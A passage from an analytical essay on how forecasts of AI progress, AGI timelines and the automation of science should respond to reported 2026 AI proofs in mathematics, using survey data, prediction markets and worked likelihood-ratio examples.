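*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) reports that three other forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of the AI Futures Project, moved their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) later during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. All three had plenty of other evidence to consider, so they may well have given the medal some weight, but it clearly didn't dominate their forecasts.

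### What people expected of AI in mathematics

Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), the central estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus was 2035 just days before the proof appeared, and Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier. In July the Metaculus estimate had still been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many users rarely update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026. When someone asked Claude about the chance of a proof in a particular 40-day period, it gave a probability of 0.05%.

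Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems were less far off, but they are harder to interpret. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with very accurate records in forecasting contests) how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by various dates. Both groups gave a median of about 20% by 2030, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave 60% by 2040.

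OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, which makes a forecast of 20% by 2030 look much too low. However, the forecasting question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication, so the proof can't count before September 2028. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed in the article, gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule. His 2% was not a forecast of what AI could do, and he will probably be right even though AI produced the proof in 2026.

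Mayland gave a probability of 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced him most. Hassabis said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. His date was only a few months too early, but he was wrong about which company would do it. Mayland had to decide whether the remark was inside knowledge or advertising, and forecasters face the same difficulty with company forecasts about biology.

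The wording also matters for Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 the median answer was December 2035, but only 17 people had made a forecast.

People also disagreed about which field AI would transform first. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) suggested that pure mathematics might be easier for AI than experimental science, because a computer can verify a theorem completely. It also described an indisputable discovery by AI as unlikely any time soon. Its reasoning about the order of the fields proved more accurate than its reasoning about timing.

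In early 2026, Singh asked in *The Epistemological Asymmetry of Artificial Intelligence across Science and Mathematics* why AI was good at discovery in empirical science but struggled with mathematics. He argued that experiments can reward partial success, whereas a derivation is either valid or invalid, and valid proofs are extremely rare among possible sequences of symbols. Within months, AI was settling some of the hardest open problems in mathematics.

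Singh's facts were mostly right. He expected progress to come from combining AI that explores with software that checks, as several of the successful systems do. But he gave too little weight to how many attempts a system can make when each one costs almost no money, and to how much better language models might become at choosing what to try. RAND's author and Singh both started from the fact that proofs are either right or wrong, but drew nearly opposite conclusions. Their disagreement is a reason to be cautious about any forecast that relies only on the kind of feedback a field provides, including a forecast that laboratory science will lag far behind.

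### Does a surprise in one field justify shorter forecasts in another?

Häggström, a mathematician, thinks AI results in mathematics do predict automation, at least of AI research. He argues that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to improve AI, so the results of 2026 suggest that AI systems may soon be able to build better successors. One reply is that the Riemann hypothesis may have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, who works on the dangers of advanced AI, accepted this but answered that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might be "easier than expected" too.

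Soares's answer is reasonable for AI research, since researchers can test many new algorithms within hours or days. It is less convincing for biology, because even if the idea behind a new cancer drug also turned out to be easier to find than anyone expected, the trial would still take years. Better AI research could help biologists indirectly by producing systems that need fewer experiments, though nobody knows how many fewer.

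A result can also be very surprising without being strong evidence. Suppose the forecaster in the invented example had thought the proofs almost impossible in 2026, with a probability of 0.008 if science follows and 0.006 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio would still be 1.33, and the forecast would rise only to 47%.

A surprise should change forecasts in other fields when it changes our view of something that affects them all, such as the general pace of AI progress. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pace is either fast or slow. AI has a 60% chance of automating empirical science by 2036 if the pace is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. A forecaster who gives the fast pace a one in three chance starts at 40% overall.

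| How much likelier the proofs are if the pace is fast | Chance that the pace is fast | Forecast for empirical science |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 33% | 40% |
| 4 times | 67% | 50% |
| 10 times | 83% | 55% |
| 100 times | 98% | 59% |

The proofs cannot raise the forecast above 60%, however impressive they are, because they are evidence only about the pace of AI progress. A forecaster who is certain that progress is fast still has to estimate how long the experiments will take. The proofs would move the forecast even less if the gap between 60% and 30% were smaller.

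The proofs might also have come early because companies spent far more on mathematics than forecasters had assumed. In that case, the proofs are evidence about spending, and would shorten forecasts for automating biology only if companies were about to spend heavily on biology too.

A forecaster can expect rapid progress in one field and slow progress in another. Mayland was well above the expert median on the Millennium problems but well below it on driverless taxis. The median expert expected driverless taxis to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while Mayland expected 2.2%. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because taxi companies have to expand city by city and comply with new regulations in each. Laboratory science has similar delays, although new research methods don't usually need approval from each city.

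### Failures that nobody reports

A forecaster also needs to know how many problems an AI system tried and failed to solve, and companies seldom publish this. Suppose a strong system solves 10% of famous open problems and a weak one solves 1%. If a company names one problem in advance and its system solves it, the likelihood ratio in favour of the system being strong is 10.

Suppose the company tries 300 problems and announces only that its system has solved a famous one. A strong system would almost certainly solve at least one of the 300, but a weak system would do so about 95% of the time. The ratio falls to about 1.05, so the announcement is very weak evidence of a strong system, even though the proof is just as correct. Disclosing that the system had solved 30 of the 300 would leave little doubt that it was strong.

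A list of solved problems leaves out the failures, so a forecaster can learn more from OpenAI's disclosure that it got full or partial results on roughly 9% of about 4,000 problems. The AlphaProof Nexus count, nine solved out of 353, is useful for the same reason. Selective reporting is much less of a concern with the Riemann hypothesis because, as Yudkowsky noted, people had named it in advance.

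The number of failed attempts at a single problem matters too. Neuroskeptic assumes that a vast number came before the Riemann proof. If the true number were in the dozens, a laboratory might be able to run a similar search. If it were in the millions, the method would be useful only where a computer can do the checking. The count would also help distinguish good judgement about what to try from an enormous amount of trial and error.

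### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The most detailed recent survey of experts predates the autumn results. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost no more than five times as much as a person. Respondents forecast when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

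The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough overall probability of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

This definition covers a theoretical physicist's work but leaves out the physical part of a biologist's, so AI could meet it while people still ran the laboratories. AGI in this sense is also not strictly necessary for automating a science, because AI might do that without being able to replace lawyers or teachers.

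Some evidence suggests that the panel was too cautious. It also forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the poll had closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours. But programs are quick to test, so an underestimate of progress in software is more relevant to forecasts about mathematics than to forecasts about cell biology.

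*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) covers a question closer to science. In Anthropic's surveys, 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Anthropic polled 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), so these answers also came before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs.

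The 91% is the share of employees who said they expected such a discovery, not the probability that it will happen. If every employee thought it was 60% likely, all of them could say they expected it. A single discovery would also fall far short of automating empirical science. AI might earn a Nobel Prize for an idea in theoretical physics, or for a prediction that human biologists then spend three years testing.

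Anthropic's staff know about unreleased models, but they also have a commercial interest in AI, and their experience of it is unusual. Among those surveyed, 59% of staff said they finish tasks suited to AI in a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Much of an AI company's work is programming, where AI helps most. If the staff expect laboratories to change as fast as their own jobs have, they are extrapolating from one field to another, as people do when they predict the automation of biology from AI results in mathematical proof.

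Scientists largely agree on the modest prediction that AI will speed up research. Liao and colleagues found that 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expect AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. The respondents were ChatGPT users, so probably few of them were sceptical of AI.

Forecasts had changed only a little before the autumn. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, reported slightly earlier dates than before, but its model covers the automation of programming rather than science.

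The clearest revision since the Riemann proof was to forecasts about P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz reports that within about a week, a prediction market's implied chance of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, a likelihood ratio of at least 19. He calls the rise an overreaction, although he also thinks 5% was too low. A large change is at least plausible here because P versus NP, like the Riemann hypothesis, needs a proof, which Lean can check. The ratio of 1.33 from the invented example would raise a 5% forecast about laboratory science to less than 7%.
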